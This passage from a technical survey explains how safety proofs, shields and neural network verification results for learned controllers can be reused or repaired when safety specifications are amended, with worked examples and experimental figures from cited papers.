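The cart needs no new proof, because the old certificate shows that it avoids places 0 and 1, which entails that it avoids place 0. The operator should store the certificate with the unsafe region it was made for and add the entailment as a second step. If a later amendment forbids place 1 again, the stored proof still covers it. Alternatively, the operator can check only the weaker step condition, which never applies inside the old unsafe region because B is positive there.

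Other versions of the step condition react differently. Abate and colleagues, working in continuous time, require B to be falling wherever it is exactly zero. That doesn't depend on the unsafe region at all, though it is too strict for the robot, whose s stays constant under full braking. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, let B rise along a run of length T, but only at a rate below

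(lowest B in the unsafe region − highest B in the starting states) / T.

With a time horizon of T = 10, a lowest unsafe value of 5 and a highest starting value of 0, B may rise at any rate below 0.5. If a new obstacle appears where B is 2, the separation condition still holds, but B must now rise at a rate below 0.2 everywhere, including far from the obstacle. In this version, enlarging the unsafe region can break both the separation condition and the rate condition, while shrinking it can't break either.

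### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

Lv and colleagues designed their repair method for tightenings, in which a new obstacle appears after a neural policy and its neural certificate are already in use. The method changes the policy and certificate only inside a repair region, a box around the obstacle. By default, the box extends twice the obstacle's width beyond it on each side, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 gets a box from 0 to 5. Inside the box, a local certificate B_new replaces the old one, and a local policy can replace the old policy. B_new must be at most 0 wherever the system can enter the box and positive on the obstacle, and it must satisfy the step condition in the rest of the box.

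The two certificates also have to fit together where runs cross the edge of the box. Reachability analysis finds the states just before and after each crossing, and the tool then checks two inequalities:

Entry: α · (highest B_new after entry) ≤ λ · (lowest B before entry)

Exit: (highest B after exit) ≤ α · λ′ · (lowest B_new before exit)

Here α is a positive factor that rescales B_new, and λ′ is the constant in the step condition inside the box. Along safe runs all these values are zero or negative, so a large α makes the entry condition easier to meet and a small α makes the exit condition easier to meet. Some safe repairs may fail this test, since safety requires only B_new ≤ 0 on entry and B ≤ 0 on exit.

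The search for B_new has up to three stages:

1. **Certificate only.** The tool keeps the policy and all but the last layer of an earlier certificate network, and shifts and stretches the new box to match the region that network was made for. The last layer is a weighted sum, so the conditions on B_new are linear inequalities in its weights. A linear program looks for weights that satisfy them all.
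2. **Certificate and policy.** If some inequalities remain violated, the tool trains the policy to reduce the total violation, and solves the linear program again after each change.
3. **Local retraining.** If time runs out, the tool trains a new policy and a new certificate, but only inside the box.

Replacing 2.4 − s with 2.48 − s was a repair of the first kind, since it changed one weight and left the feature s alone. The linear program checks the conditions only at grid points. To cover the states in between, it requires a margin at each point, calculated from the grid spacing and limits on how fast the functions can change.

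Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. All 20 repairs succeeded. Retraining the policy and certificate for the whole state space finished within the two-hour limit in only three cases, each time for the first obstacle.

| Task | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
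| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | over 7,200 s | 932 s | 83–86 s |

In the three cases where retraining finished, repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. The reported average speedup of 17.3 is the mean of these three numbers, so it excludes the other 17 obstacles, where the advantage was probably larger.

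Much of the saving comes from working in a small box rather than from reusing the old certificate. Lv and colleagues also timed local retraining from scratch, which finished for every obstacle in 173 to 715 seconds. Reuse saved additional time. For the third obstacle on B1, local retraining took 204 seconds and the first stage took 11.

Fifteen of the 20 repairs needed only the first stage, and all 15 started from a certificate that an earlier repair had produced. On Mountain Car and the pendulum, the first two stages failed for every obstacle when repair started from the original certificate, so the first repair takes the most computation.

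After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned on average 16.2 per cent less reward (the score a policy is trained to maximise) than the original policy. Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield, a runtime component that overrides unsafe actions. A shield needs no repair but uses computing time on every run. Averaged over 200 runs with one obstacle, it took about 1.3 seconds per run on B1 and 7 seconds on the pendulum, so repair uses less computing time overall after roughly 50 runs on B1 and 130 on the pendulum. The shield may be the better choice for a short-lived obstacle.

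### What localised repair assumes

The method handles only added unsafe regions, and the old unsafe region must lie entirely outside the box. This restricts the choice of box for Amendment C, which adds the strip between 2 and 3. The default box from 0 to 5 would overlap the old unsafe region, so the engineers would have to extend the box only to the right.

The box would also have to extend far enough for the robot to brake. A robot that starts at rest at 6.5 and accelerates left at the full rate enters the box at p = 5 with s = 3.5, and a local policy can still stop it in time. If it starts at rest at 20 and accelerates in the same way, s falls to 3 by p = 11.5, so the box must reach at least that far. A small change to the rule can therefore require changing the policy over much of the state space.

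The experiments show the same sensitivity to size. Lv and colleagues scaled the default margin around the third obstacle. At 60 per cent, all three stages failed on every task, perhaps because the policy had too little room to steer around it. At 140 per cent, the first stage no longer succeeded on any task, and two of the four tasks needed local retraining.

The proof also requires that the system start outside every box and never step directly from one box into another, though engineers can treat neighbouring obstacles as one large obstacle. The proof assumes that the world model and the obstacle's position are exact. If engineers know how large the errors can be, Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacle to allow for them. The system also has to stay safe during the repair, which took more than 15 minutes for the first obstacle on the pendulum.

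### Refining control barrier functions

A control barrier function doesn't depend on a particular policy. It defines a set of safe states and guarantees that, in each of them, some available control keeps the system inside the set. Positive values mark safe states, the reverse of the sign convention for B. A safety filter leaves the policy's action unchanged if it satisfies the function's condition, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. The policy needs no separate proof, so only the function has to be updated after an amendment.

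In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Tonkens and Herbert (2022) update a control barrier function by warm-starting the value-function recursion from it, so the converged result is conservative. The method needs a known world model and known obstacles, and its grid limits it to about six state variables. They suggest using it for changes such as stronger wind and weaker controls, which alter the world model rather than the specification.

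Tonkens and Herbert also state that no step of the recursion makes the function less safe, and that a system could therefore use it before it converges. This holds after a loosening if the old function was valid, because a state then counts as safe only if the system can get from it to a state that is actually safe. It also holds after a tightening if the old function was the exact value function. But it doesn't hold for every starting function. Suppose a vehicle without brakes is rolling towards a wall, and the function is wrongly positive near the wall and negative further back. The recursion copies the positive values backwards, so for a while it wrongly labels more states safe. An operator who starts from a learned or hand-made function should therefore wait for convergence.

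HJ-Patch avoids this problem because it can only lower values. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian et al., 2023) tested it on learned barrier functions for simulated quadcopters, using a controller that would crash them without a filter. With four state variables, patching reduced unsafe runs from 53 per cent to 4 per cent. Updating the whole grid reduced them to 2 per cent but took about 14 times as much computation. With six variables, patching reduced unsafe runs from 57 per cent to 0.7 per cent with a hundredth of the computation of a whole-grid update. The remaining failures are possible because the proof covers only the grid points, and these grids were coarse.

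### Certificates for many unsafe regions

Engineers who expect frequent changes can train a network in advance to propose certificates. Abate and colleagues did this for a simulated car. Their network takes a set of possible starting states and returns the coefficients of a quadratic function, and an SMT solver then checks whether that function is a valid certificate for the current obstacles. Obstacles aren't an input to the network, so a new obstacle changes only the solver's check. A bad proposal doesn't make the car unsafe, because the solver rejects it. After a rejection, the car tries a different control, and it stops if that fails too.

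Each certificate had to be ready within two seconds. The network and solver together took less than 0.7 seconds and succeeded in 99 per cent of cases, whereas a tool that built each certificate from scratch met the deadline in 78 per cent. The preparation took ten hours and used 5,414 valid certificates for training. Each certificate covers only the next short stretch of driving, and only while the car stays within a region estimated from simulations.

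If engineers know how an obstacle will move, they can make the certificate depend on time. On the benchmarks in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026), such certificates gave higher lower bounds on the probability of staying safe than fixed ones did.

A single learned function can also take the obstacle as an input, but it does not prove safety around any obstacle until it has been checked for that obstacle. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, trained such functions for a robot arm with seven joints. The arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6 per cent of trials with one fixed obstacle and in 83.8 per cent with four possible positions. With obstacles of random position and size, the figure fell to 33 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the planned movements hit something. Ravula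 and Ramesh attribute the drop to too few training examples for so many obstacles, and to the use of examples from a planner that ignored obstacles. The function therefore had little training on the states the arm visits when avoiding an obstacle.

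## Shields and controllers synthesised for amended temporal requirements

A shield sits between a neural policy and the system and overrides unsafe actions, so the operator doesn't have to prove anything about the policy. As with a safety filter, the guarantee depends only on the shield and the world model. After an amendment, the operator recomputes the shield and leaves the policy unchanged, which works even if the policy's supplier keeps its weights secret.

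### Computing a shield as a game

The computation treats safety as a game between a controller and its environment. In each state the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the world model allows for that action. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can always win. With finitely many states, a program can find it by elimination:

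W₀ = all safe states

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in Wₖ

When a round removes no states, the remaining states form the winning region W. The states outside W are the finite counterpart of the backward reachable set.

The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so the shield always leaves the controller an action to take. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, state the guarantee for every possible learned controller, so nobody has to verify the one in use. The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it blocks an action only if the environment could respond in a way that makes a violation unavoidable.

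For the robot on the line, the shield for the original rule lets the policy choose any acceleration that keeps the stopping point s above 2, and brakes otherwise. Amendment C raises this threshold to 3. The policy that violated C on its own is safe under the new shield, provided the robot starts with s above 3.

A safe system may still do its job badly if its policy was trained under the old rule and keeps proposing actions that the new rule forbids. Corsi and colleagues replace a blocked action with the nearest allowed one, which doesn't guarantee good long-term performance, and their simulated robot sometimes got stuck. After a large amendment, the operator may therefore want to retrain the policy even though safety doesn't require it.

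### One shield for each requirement

Corsi and colleagues study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, so its specification keeps changing. Each possible specification is a combination of simple requirements, such as "stay out of this cell". Preparing a shield in advance for every combination of n requirements would take 2ⁿ computations, while computing each shield from scratch when the robot needs it causes delays. Their method prepares one maximally permissive shield per requirement, which takes n computations, and combines the relevant ones at runtime.

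To see how the combination works, suppose a vehicle drives along a road with seven lanes. At each step it advances one row and must shift one lane left or right. It starts in lane 4 of row 0. One requirement is to avoid a hole in lane 5 of row 3, and another is to avoid a post in lane 3 of the same row. The rest of the road is clear.

| Position | Hole shield allows | Post shield allows | Both allow | After removing dead ends |
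|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2, lane 2 | left, right | left | left | left |
| Row 2, lane 4 | left | right | nothing | removed |
| Row 2, lane 6 | right | left, right | right | right |
| Row 1, lane 3 | left, right | left, right | left, right | left |
| Row 1, lane 5 | left, right | left, right | left, right | right |

In lane 4 of row 2, the hole shield allows only left and the post shield allows only right, so the vehicle has no allowed move. The intersection alone is therefore not a valid shield. The tool removes this dead end and every move that could lead to it, which leaves the vehicle one move in each of the two positions in row 1. Removing moves can create new dead ends, so the tool repeats this step until none remain.

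The result is again maximally permissive. A controller that satisfies both requirements also satisfies each one separately, so both shields allow all its moves, and so does their intersection. This argument would fail if either shield blocked more moves than necessary.

Removing dead ends uses the same elimination procedure as computing a shield from scratch, but runs faster because the intersection has already discarded many moves. In the experiments, the coarsest grid divided the robot's surroundings into 400 cells, each a possible obstacle, so preparing a shield for every combination would have required about 10¹²⁰ shields. Preparing the individual shields took 3 to 19 minutes, including building the model. On 70 random navigation problems, combining them was almost always faster than recomputing from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. An update still took between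 a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the simulated robot chose an action every 0.1 seconds. Updates are therefore fast enough for an amendment announced in advance, but too slow for a real robot that has to update its shield at every step.

If an amendment withdraws a requirement, the operator leaves its shield out of the combination. If it adds a requirement for which no shield has been prepared, the tool must compute one but can reuse the others. Switching shields during operation also requires a safe handover, and *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) treats this as a separate requirement.

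### Shields built from parametric proofs

A shield can also come from a general proof instead of a search through states. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train at position x with speed v that must stop before it passes a point e. The train may always brake, at a rate B. It may accelerate at a rate A for the next control cycle, of length T, only if it could still stop in time afterwards:

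x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position at the end of the cycle, and the last gives its braking distance from there. An expert uses a proof assistant to prove once that a train satisfying this condition never passes e. At runtime, the shield only evaluates the inequality.

The proof treats e as a symbol, so it covers every value of e. If an amendment moves the stopping point, the operator can substitute the new value for e, as long as the train can still stop in time when the change takes effect. At 20 metres per second with B = 1, the train needs 200 metres to stop, so the guarantee would not hold for a new stopping point 150 metres ahead. An amendment that changes the form of the rule, for example by adding a speed limit near stations, needs a new proof.

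Feng and colleagues designed their shields mainly to adapt to knowledge about the environment. Suppose B is again 1, but the train's brakes respond imperfectly and the shield can rely on a braking rate of only 0.5. At 20 metres per second, it must allow 400 metres for braking. If measurements later show that the rate is at least 0.8, the distance falls to 250 metres and the shield can let the train accelerate for longer. Each estimate has a small chance of being wrong, which the shield subtracts from a fixed risk budget, such as one in a million for the whole run. The framework forbids these adjustable estimates in the safety condition, so new measurements can change which actions count as safe without changing the specification.

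### Rules that tolerate some risk

The game above forbids all violations. If a specification instead allows them with a small probability, there may be no single most permissive shield. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with an example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A fair coin decides which of two junctions a vehicle reaches. At each junction, one turn is safe and the other leads to a crash. The specification allows a crash probability of at most 0.5.

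A policy that takes the bad turn at only one of the junctions satisfies the specification, while a policy that takes it at both always crashes. At the junction the vehicle has reached, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the other. A shield that allows the bad turn at both junctions is unsafe, and one that blocks it at either overrides some policy that satisfies the specification. Heck and colleagues show that this conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

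The method of Corsi and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over directly, because it needs a unique most permissive shield for each requirement. Changing shields mid-run also becomes dangerous. A shield that allows the bad turn only at the left junction is safe, and so is one that allows it only at the right. But if the operator installs the shield that allows the bad turn at a junction after seeing the vehicle reach it, a policy that always takes the bad turn will always crash. Heck and colleagues therefore update their shields only between runs.

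### Requirements that something eventually happens

Many specifications also contain liveness requirements, which demand that something good eventually happens. These have no single most permissive controller either. Suppose a robot next to its charger must eventually plug itself in. It may wait any finite number of steps first, so for any limit on waiting, a controller with a higher limit is more permissive and still correct. But a controller with no limit also permits waiting forever, which violates the requirement.

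Intersecting controllers doesn't work for liveness. Suppose a robot in a three-cell corridor must move at every step and keep returning to both a charger at the left end and a depot at the right. From the middle cell, a controller made for the charger may always go left, and one made for the depot may always go right. They have no move in common there, as in lane 4 of the road example. The requirements in that example really did conflict, but this robot can meet both of its requirements by alternating between left and right each time it reaches the middle.

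Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, represent infinitely many successful strategies in one compact data structure, called a strategy template. A template restricts the controller's moves without fixing when it must make them. It has three lists:

- moves that the controller must never make;
- moves that it may make only finitely often;
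- groups of moves from which it must choose again and again if it keeps getting the opportunity.

In the corridor, the charger's template says that if a robot keeps returning to the middle, it must also keep going left from there. The depot's template has the same rule for going right. The tool can merge the two templates by combining their lists, and a robot that alternates between left and right obeys both. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) defines a template as winning if every run that obeys it satisfies the requirement. A winning template therefore remains valid when an amendment only loosens the requirement.

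Merged lists can conflict, for example if one template forbids every move in a group that the other needs, and the tool then has to compute a new template. The method is incomplete, so it can fail to find a controller that exists, but the prototype of Anand and colleagues found every winning state in all 1,400 of their benchmark games. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and Raha (2025) later used templates to shield learned policies, and tested them on a mobile robot that received new requirements while running. Their shields have a setting for how strongly they interfere with the policy.

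### Adding a goal to a running controller

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a whole controller that satisfies a temporal specification however the environment behaves. If the goal changes while the controller is running, synthesising again from the specification alone can give the wrong result. Suppose a robot has to visit rooms A, B and C in that order, and has already visited A when somebody asks it to deliver a parcel as well. A controller synthesised for both goals from that point on would send the robot back to A.

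De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, solve this problem for LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs. They "progress" the old goal through the history h of what has already happened, which means rewriting it as the part still to be done. Here, that part is "visit B, then C". The robot's new task is

prog(φ_old, h) ∧ φ_new

Their algorithm represents each goal as an automaton, a graph whose current state records how much of the goal the run has completed. It works in four steps:

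1. Store the automaton of every goal the agent has adopted, and update its current state as the run continues.
2. When a new goal arrives, build an automaton for it.
3. Combine all the automata into one game that begins from their current states.
4. Solve the game by working backwards from the states in which every goal is complete. This gives either a new strategy or a proof that no strategy can satisfy all the goals.

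Storing the automata helps because building them is usually the slowest part of synthesis. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula. If it were exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a formula of length 6 would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. De Giacomo and colleagues note that such growth is rare in practice, but the worst case puts the incremental problem in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis. They also prove that progression doesn't add a third exponential, even though it can make a formula exponentially longer, because it changes only the automaton's starting state and never adds to its size.

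They tested this algorithm against a version that rewrites the old goals as formulas and rebuilds the automata each time. Both had an hour for each of the 37 problems, which had 1,230 goals in total. The version with stored automata added 892 goals and the other added 692. In the simplest plant-watering problem, the version with stored automata averaged 9 seconds per goal and the other averaged 155.

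The savings disappeared when rebuilding old automata was not the bottleneck. For counters with nine or ten bits, both versions ran out of time building an automaton for the counter itself, before adding any goals. In a driving task with seven or more locations, both ran out of memory after the same number of goals, because they had to construct the same combined game and storing the old automata does not make that game smaller.

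Editing a controller may take less work than synthesising a new one if an amendment requires only a small change. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, look for the smallest set of edits that makes an existing controller satisfy an added requirement. An edit changes the controller's output in one state or redirects transitions between states. In their example, a controller gives two clients access to a shared resource in turn, whether or not they request it. A new requirement forbids access without a request. The repair changes one output and redirects five transitions, and the tool shows runs that explain why the edits are necessary.

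The search time is polynomial in the controller's size but exponential in the number of edits. A controller with 100 states has at least 10,000 possible redirections and about 50 million pairs of redirections. The method is therefore most useful for amendments that affect only a few of the controller's decisions.

### Specifications that a tool repairs by itself

Synthesis from GR(1), the fragment of temporal logic used for the braking contracts, does not take doubly exponential time. As in those contracts, the guarantees no longer apply when an assumption about the environment fails. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that rewrites the specification when this happens and computes a new shield while the system runs.

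One of their examples is a pump in a mine. It must switch on after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because pumping could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees contradict each other. The tool pauses the policy and takes these steps:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what happened.
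2. It checks whether a controller can still satisfy all the guarantees.
3. If none can, it computes a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation, and uses it to weaken the guarantees until a controller exists.

The pump's repaired guarantee requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. In simulations where high water and methane could coincide, the policy with the repaired shield succeeded in every run. Policies with fixed shields never succeeded, and two policies trained to respect the constraints without a shield succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. But success here means satisfying the repaired guarantees, so the perfect score shows only that the tool enforced the specification it had generated.

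If the tool weakens an assumption, the controller still enforces everything people agreed, because it has to keep its guarantees in more environments than before. Weakening a guarantee, however, may remove part of what they agreed. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the old guarantees entail the new ones, but the operator also needs to know whether anything has been lost. The operator can settle this by checking whether the old assumptions and the new guarantees together entail the old guarantees.

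The amended pump rule passes this check because, in a mine where high water and methane never coincide, "pump after high water unless there is methane" requires exactly what the old rule required. The answer is less obvious in the other test, a video game in which a submarine must reach divers without running out of oxygen. When oxygen began running out faster than the specification assumed, the tool kept the oxygen rule and weakened some of the requirements to reach divers. The check would show whether the submarine must still reach those divers when oxygen runs out at the normal rate.

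Adding an assumption reduces what the specification guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted the pump to eventually clear high water every time it occurs. No controller can guarantee this if methane never goes away, so they added the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. The specification now doesn't require the pump to clear the water in a mine where the methane stays. A tool that could add assumptions freely could make any guarantee achievable by assuming something that is never true.

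People should therefore approve every added assumption and every weakened guarantee. They can't always do so beforehand, because a pump with contradictory instructions has to do something in the meantime. The tool writes its changes as readable formulas, so people can review them promptly. The shield doesn't fully enforce liveness guarantees. It blocks actions that would make a guarantee impossible to meet, but a policy can still put off meeting it forever. Repairs may also take too long if the specification is large or its assumptions fail often.

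### When no controller exists

Some amendments make a specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose the road in the earlier example has only lanes 2 to 6. The vehicle can avoid the hole by steering left in row 2, or avoid the post by steering right, so each requirement has a shield on its own, but no shield enforces both. Lane 4 of row 2 is a dead end, as before. The only move from lane 2 now leads to the post, and the only move from lane 6 leads to the hole. The elimination therefore removes every position that the vehicle can reach in row 2, then both positions in row 1, and finally the start, so no policy can satisfy both requirements, regardless of training.

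Failure to find a controller doesn't always prove that none exists. It does for the given model if the tool uses elimination on a finite game or the algorithm of De Giacomo and colleagues. The grids that Corsi and colleagues use for continuous systems are deliberately cautious, so a finer grid may reveal a controller that a coarser one missed. Strategy templates can also miss a controller. Sometimes a controller exists, but not for the system's current state, as when amendment C takes effect while the robot is already moving left with s at 2.5.

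If the requirements really are incompatible, somebody has to withdraw the amendment, relax an older requirement, add an assumption or change the machine, for example by fitting stronger brakes. A counter-strategy can help them choose, because it shows how the environment can force any controller to violate the requirements.

A tool could also search for the largest set of goals that a controller can satisfy together, but this may require testing exponentially many combinations. Twenty goals have more than a million combinations, and each test is a synthesis problem. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest ranking the goals and keeping the highest-priority ones that are achievable together. A tool can then test each goal in order of priority with those it has already kept, which takes at most 20 tests. The ranking determines which requirements the system will abandon in a conflict, so the people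 responsible for the specification have to agree on it in advance.

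## Neural network proofs when the checked property changes

Many safety arguments need a proof about a neural network, such as a controller without a shield, a neural barrier certificate or a classifier. If an amendment changes the property the network must satisfy and nobody retrains the network, every neuron still computes the same function, so some of the verifier's earlier work should still be useful.

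A verification query consists of a network, an input region X and a forbidden output region Y. The verifier searches for an input in X whose output lies in Y, and the network satisfies the property if no such input exists. In the annual contest of Ladner and colleagues, one file describes the network and another the specification, so an amendment would change only the second file. But Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that existing tools treat the amended query as an entirely new problem.

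### Branch-and-bound on two neurons

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes on a positive input and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed every neuron's phase (active or inactive), the network is a linear function and easy to check. But 512 neurons have about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations of phases, so branch-and-bound fixes one neuron at a time and tries to rule out many combinations at once.

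Suppose a small network computes a robot's speed z from two sensor readings x and y, each between 0 and 4:

a = max(0, 2x − y − 5)

b = max(0, 2y − x − 5)

z = a + b

The rule forbids speeds of 5 or more. Interval propagation puts a and b between 0 and 3, so it puts z between 0 and 6, which doesn't settle the question. The verifier then splits on neuron a. If a is inactive, z equals b and is at most 3. If a is active, the intervals still allow 6, so the verifier splits again, on b. This gives three cases:

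| Case | What the verifier finds | What the argument uses |
|---|---|---|
| a inactive | z is at most 3 | Input limits and speed limit |
| a active, b inactive | z is at most 3 | Input limits and speed limit |
| a and b active | No input does this | Input limits only |

In the last case, 2x − y and 2y − x are both at least 5. Adding them gives x + y ≥ 10, but the two readings add up to at most 8, so this case cannot occur. All three cases are now closed, so the network obeys the rule.

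*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that, for larger networks, verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to limit the number of cases.

### Reusing conflicts

Each time the verifier closes a case, it has found a conflict, a combination of phases that no violating input can have. Elsaleh and colleagues store each conflict as a clause, such as "a and b are not both active", and load the clauses into a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false formulas. In later searches, the verifier skips any case that contradicts a clause. A clause can also make a split unnecessary. For example, once a is active, the clause above implies that b is inactive.

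They prove that every conflict from an old query (X, Y) remains valid for a new query (X′, Y′) on the same network if

X′ ⊆ X and Y′ ⊆ Y.

The new input region X′ must lie within the old region X, and the new output region Y′ must lie within Y. An input in X′ with the excluded phases and an output in Y′ would then also lie in X and have its output in Y, which the old search ruled out.

This condition is restrictive for amendments. Shrinking the forbidden region permits more outputs, and shrinking the input region makes the rule apply in fewer situations, so both changes loosen the specification. If the old search ended in a proof, the old specification entails the new one and no new search is needed. Conflict reuse therefore helps only if the old search found a violation or ran out of time. An operator might use it when a network has failed a strict rule and someone proposes a looser one.

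Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, all of which reuse conflicts in this way:

- **Robustness radius.** The tool searches for the largest change to a picture's pixels that can't alter its label. When it finds a violation or runs out of time at one radius, it tries a smaller one. On 1,000 handwritten digits, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 seconds to 233.5, a speedup of 1.35, and raised the number of solved cases from 160 to 185.
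- **Input splitting.** When a query about a spacecraft docking controller times out, the tool cuts the input region in half, and both halves inherit the conflicts. Over 491 queries, the average time fell from 84.1 seconds to 43.9, a speedup of 1.92.
- **Explanations.** The tool looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the label of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 pictures produced any conflicts to reuse. For those, the average set shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2 in the same time.

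The savings came from surprisingly few conflicts. In the docking task, the tool recorded about eight conflicts per query and used inherited ones less than twice, presumably because a single use can remove a large part of the tree. The stored conflicts also apply to fewer later cases than they could, because they list every phase the verifier had fixed when it closed the case, including irrelevant ones.

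In all three tasks, only the input region shrank. The theorem also covers cases where the forbidden region shrinks, but these experiments don't show how much time reuse saves in that case.

### When an amendment forbids more outputs

Suppose an amendment lowers the robot's speed limit, so that the rule now forbids speeds of 2 or more. The forbidden region has grown, so the theorem no longer applies. If the verifier loaded the old conflicts anyway, they would rule out all three cases, and it would immediately declare the network safe. That result would be wrong, because the robot's speed is 3 when x = 4 and y = 0.

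As with amendment C, the old proof narrows the search to the region the amendment adds, which here is speeds of at least 2 and below 5. If the input region also grows, a second query has to cover the new inputs and all of Y′.

The added region may not be a single box. If the forbidden region is a rectangle that grows on all four sides, the added region is a frame, which the verifier has to cut into four rectangles. With n outputs instead of two, it may need 2n boxes. A single query about the whole new region may then take less time than a separate query for each box.

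Some conflicts also remain valid. The argument that a and b can't both be active depends on the input limits but not on the speed limit, so it holds whatever speeds the rule forbids. But if engineers fit sensors that read up to 6, then x = y = 6 makes both neurons active, and the clause is false.

To find the surviving conflicts, the operator needs to know how the verifier derived them. The clauses of Elsaleh and colleagues record only the phases, but some verifiers also produce proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortens proofs that rule out each case with a weighted sum of constraints that adds up to a contradiction. Its algorithm traces which limits each sum uses and which earlier results those limits came from, then uses this trace to delete unnecessary steps. This makes proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and adds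 7 to 20 per cent to the verification time. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar trace to derive shorter conflict clauses.

Neither tool was built for amendments, but the same trace would show which conflicts depend on the forbidden outputs. The trace has to follow each conflict back through every step it relies on, because the dependence can be indirect. In one example, the verifier works backwards from the output limit to show that a neuron is inactive. Any later step that uses this result depends on the output limit, even if it doesn't use the limit directly. PICID also simplifies each query before the search, and its proofs don't cover this step, so an operator would have to make sure that no simplification relied on the old output limit.

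Even a conflict that did use the old limit may remain valid. When a is active and b inactive, the input limits show that z = 2x − y − 5 is at most 3. This rules out any speed above 3, so the argument still works if an amendment lowers the limit from 5 to 4. The verifier can check this with arithmetic alone, by putting the new limit into the old weighted sum and seeing whether it still gives a contradiction. For a limit of 4, all three cases stay closed, so the verifier does not need to search again.

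When some cases reopen, the verifier can continue from them instead of starting at the top of the tree. This is always sound because the old cases together cover every possible input, whatever the rule forbids. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) starts from an old tree in this way after a network's weights change. If the old cases still divide the inputs finely enough, the verifier computes limits only for them and skips the intermediate cases, which make up almost half of a tree with two branches at each split. It also doesn't have to choose the splits again. With a speed limit of 2, the first two cases reopen, and a search of either soon finds a violation.

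### Proof templates

Conflict reuse requires the input region to shrink. Proof templates also work when the region grows or moves, because they compare queries at the network's intermediate layers instead of at its input.

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*. A verifier based on over-approximation pushes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. After proving that every point in a set T at some layer k leads to an acceptable output, the verifier stores T as a template. For a later query, it computes the set of values at layer k and checks whether that set lies inside T. If it does, the query is proved and the verifier skips the remaining layers. If not, the verifier continues as usual, so a failed match adds time but doesn't affect soundness.

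Two queries can match inside the network even if their input regions hardly overlap. Fischer and colleagues compared two kinds of change to pictures of handwritten digits. One lets every pixel change slightly, and the other lets the four pixels of a small square take any value. Neither input region contains the other. The verifier over-approximates the internal values that each kind of change can produce. In a classifier trained to be robust, the resulting set for the square lay inside the set for slight changes 61 per cent of the time after the first layer and 83 per cent after the fifth. This is partly because the over-approximations become looser with every layer, and partly because the network tends to map similar pictures to similar internal values.

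Templates are therefore useful when an amendment changes which disturbances a classifier must withstand. They are less robust when it changes which outputs are acceptable, because each template is proved for one output rule. The proof still holds if the new rule is looser, but if the rule is stricter, the verifier has to propagate the template through the remaining layers again. If the template passes, every stored query that matched it is also proved under the new rule, without further computation for individual queries.

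A template is likely to fail this test. To match as many queries as possible, the tools enlarge each template until the verifier can barely prove it, which leaves little slack for a stricter rule. An operator who expects stricter output rules could also keep some smaller templates, which would match fewer queries but be more likely to pass.

### When templates save time

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup. For a network with L layers and templates at layer k, it is

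speedup = 1 / (1 + h − ρ(L − k)/L)

where ρ is the share of queries that match a template. The last term is the work saved by skipping layers. The overhead h, measured as a fraction of the normal verification time, is

h = λm/r + ηm/(Lν)

for m templates and r queries. Here λ is the cost of making one template, counted in full verification runs, η is the time needed to compare a query with one template, and ν is the time needed to process one layer.

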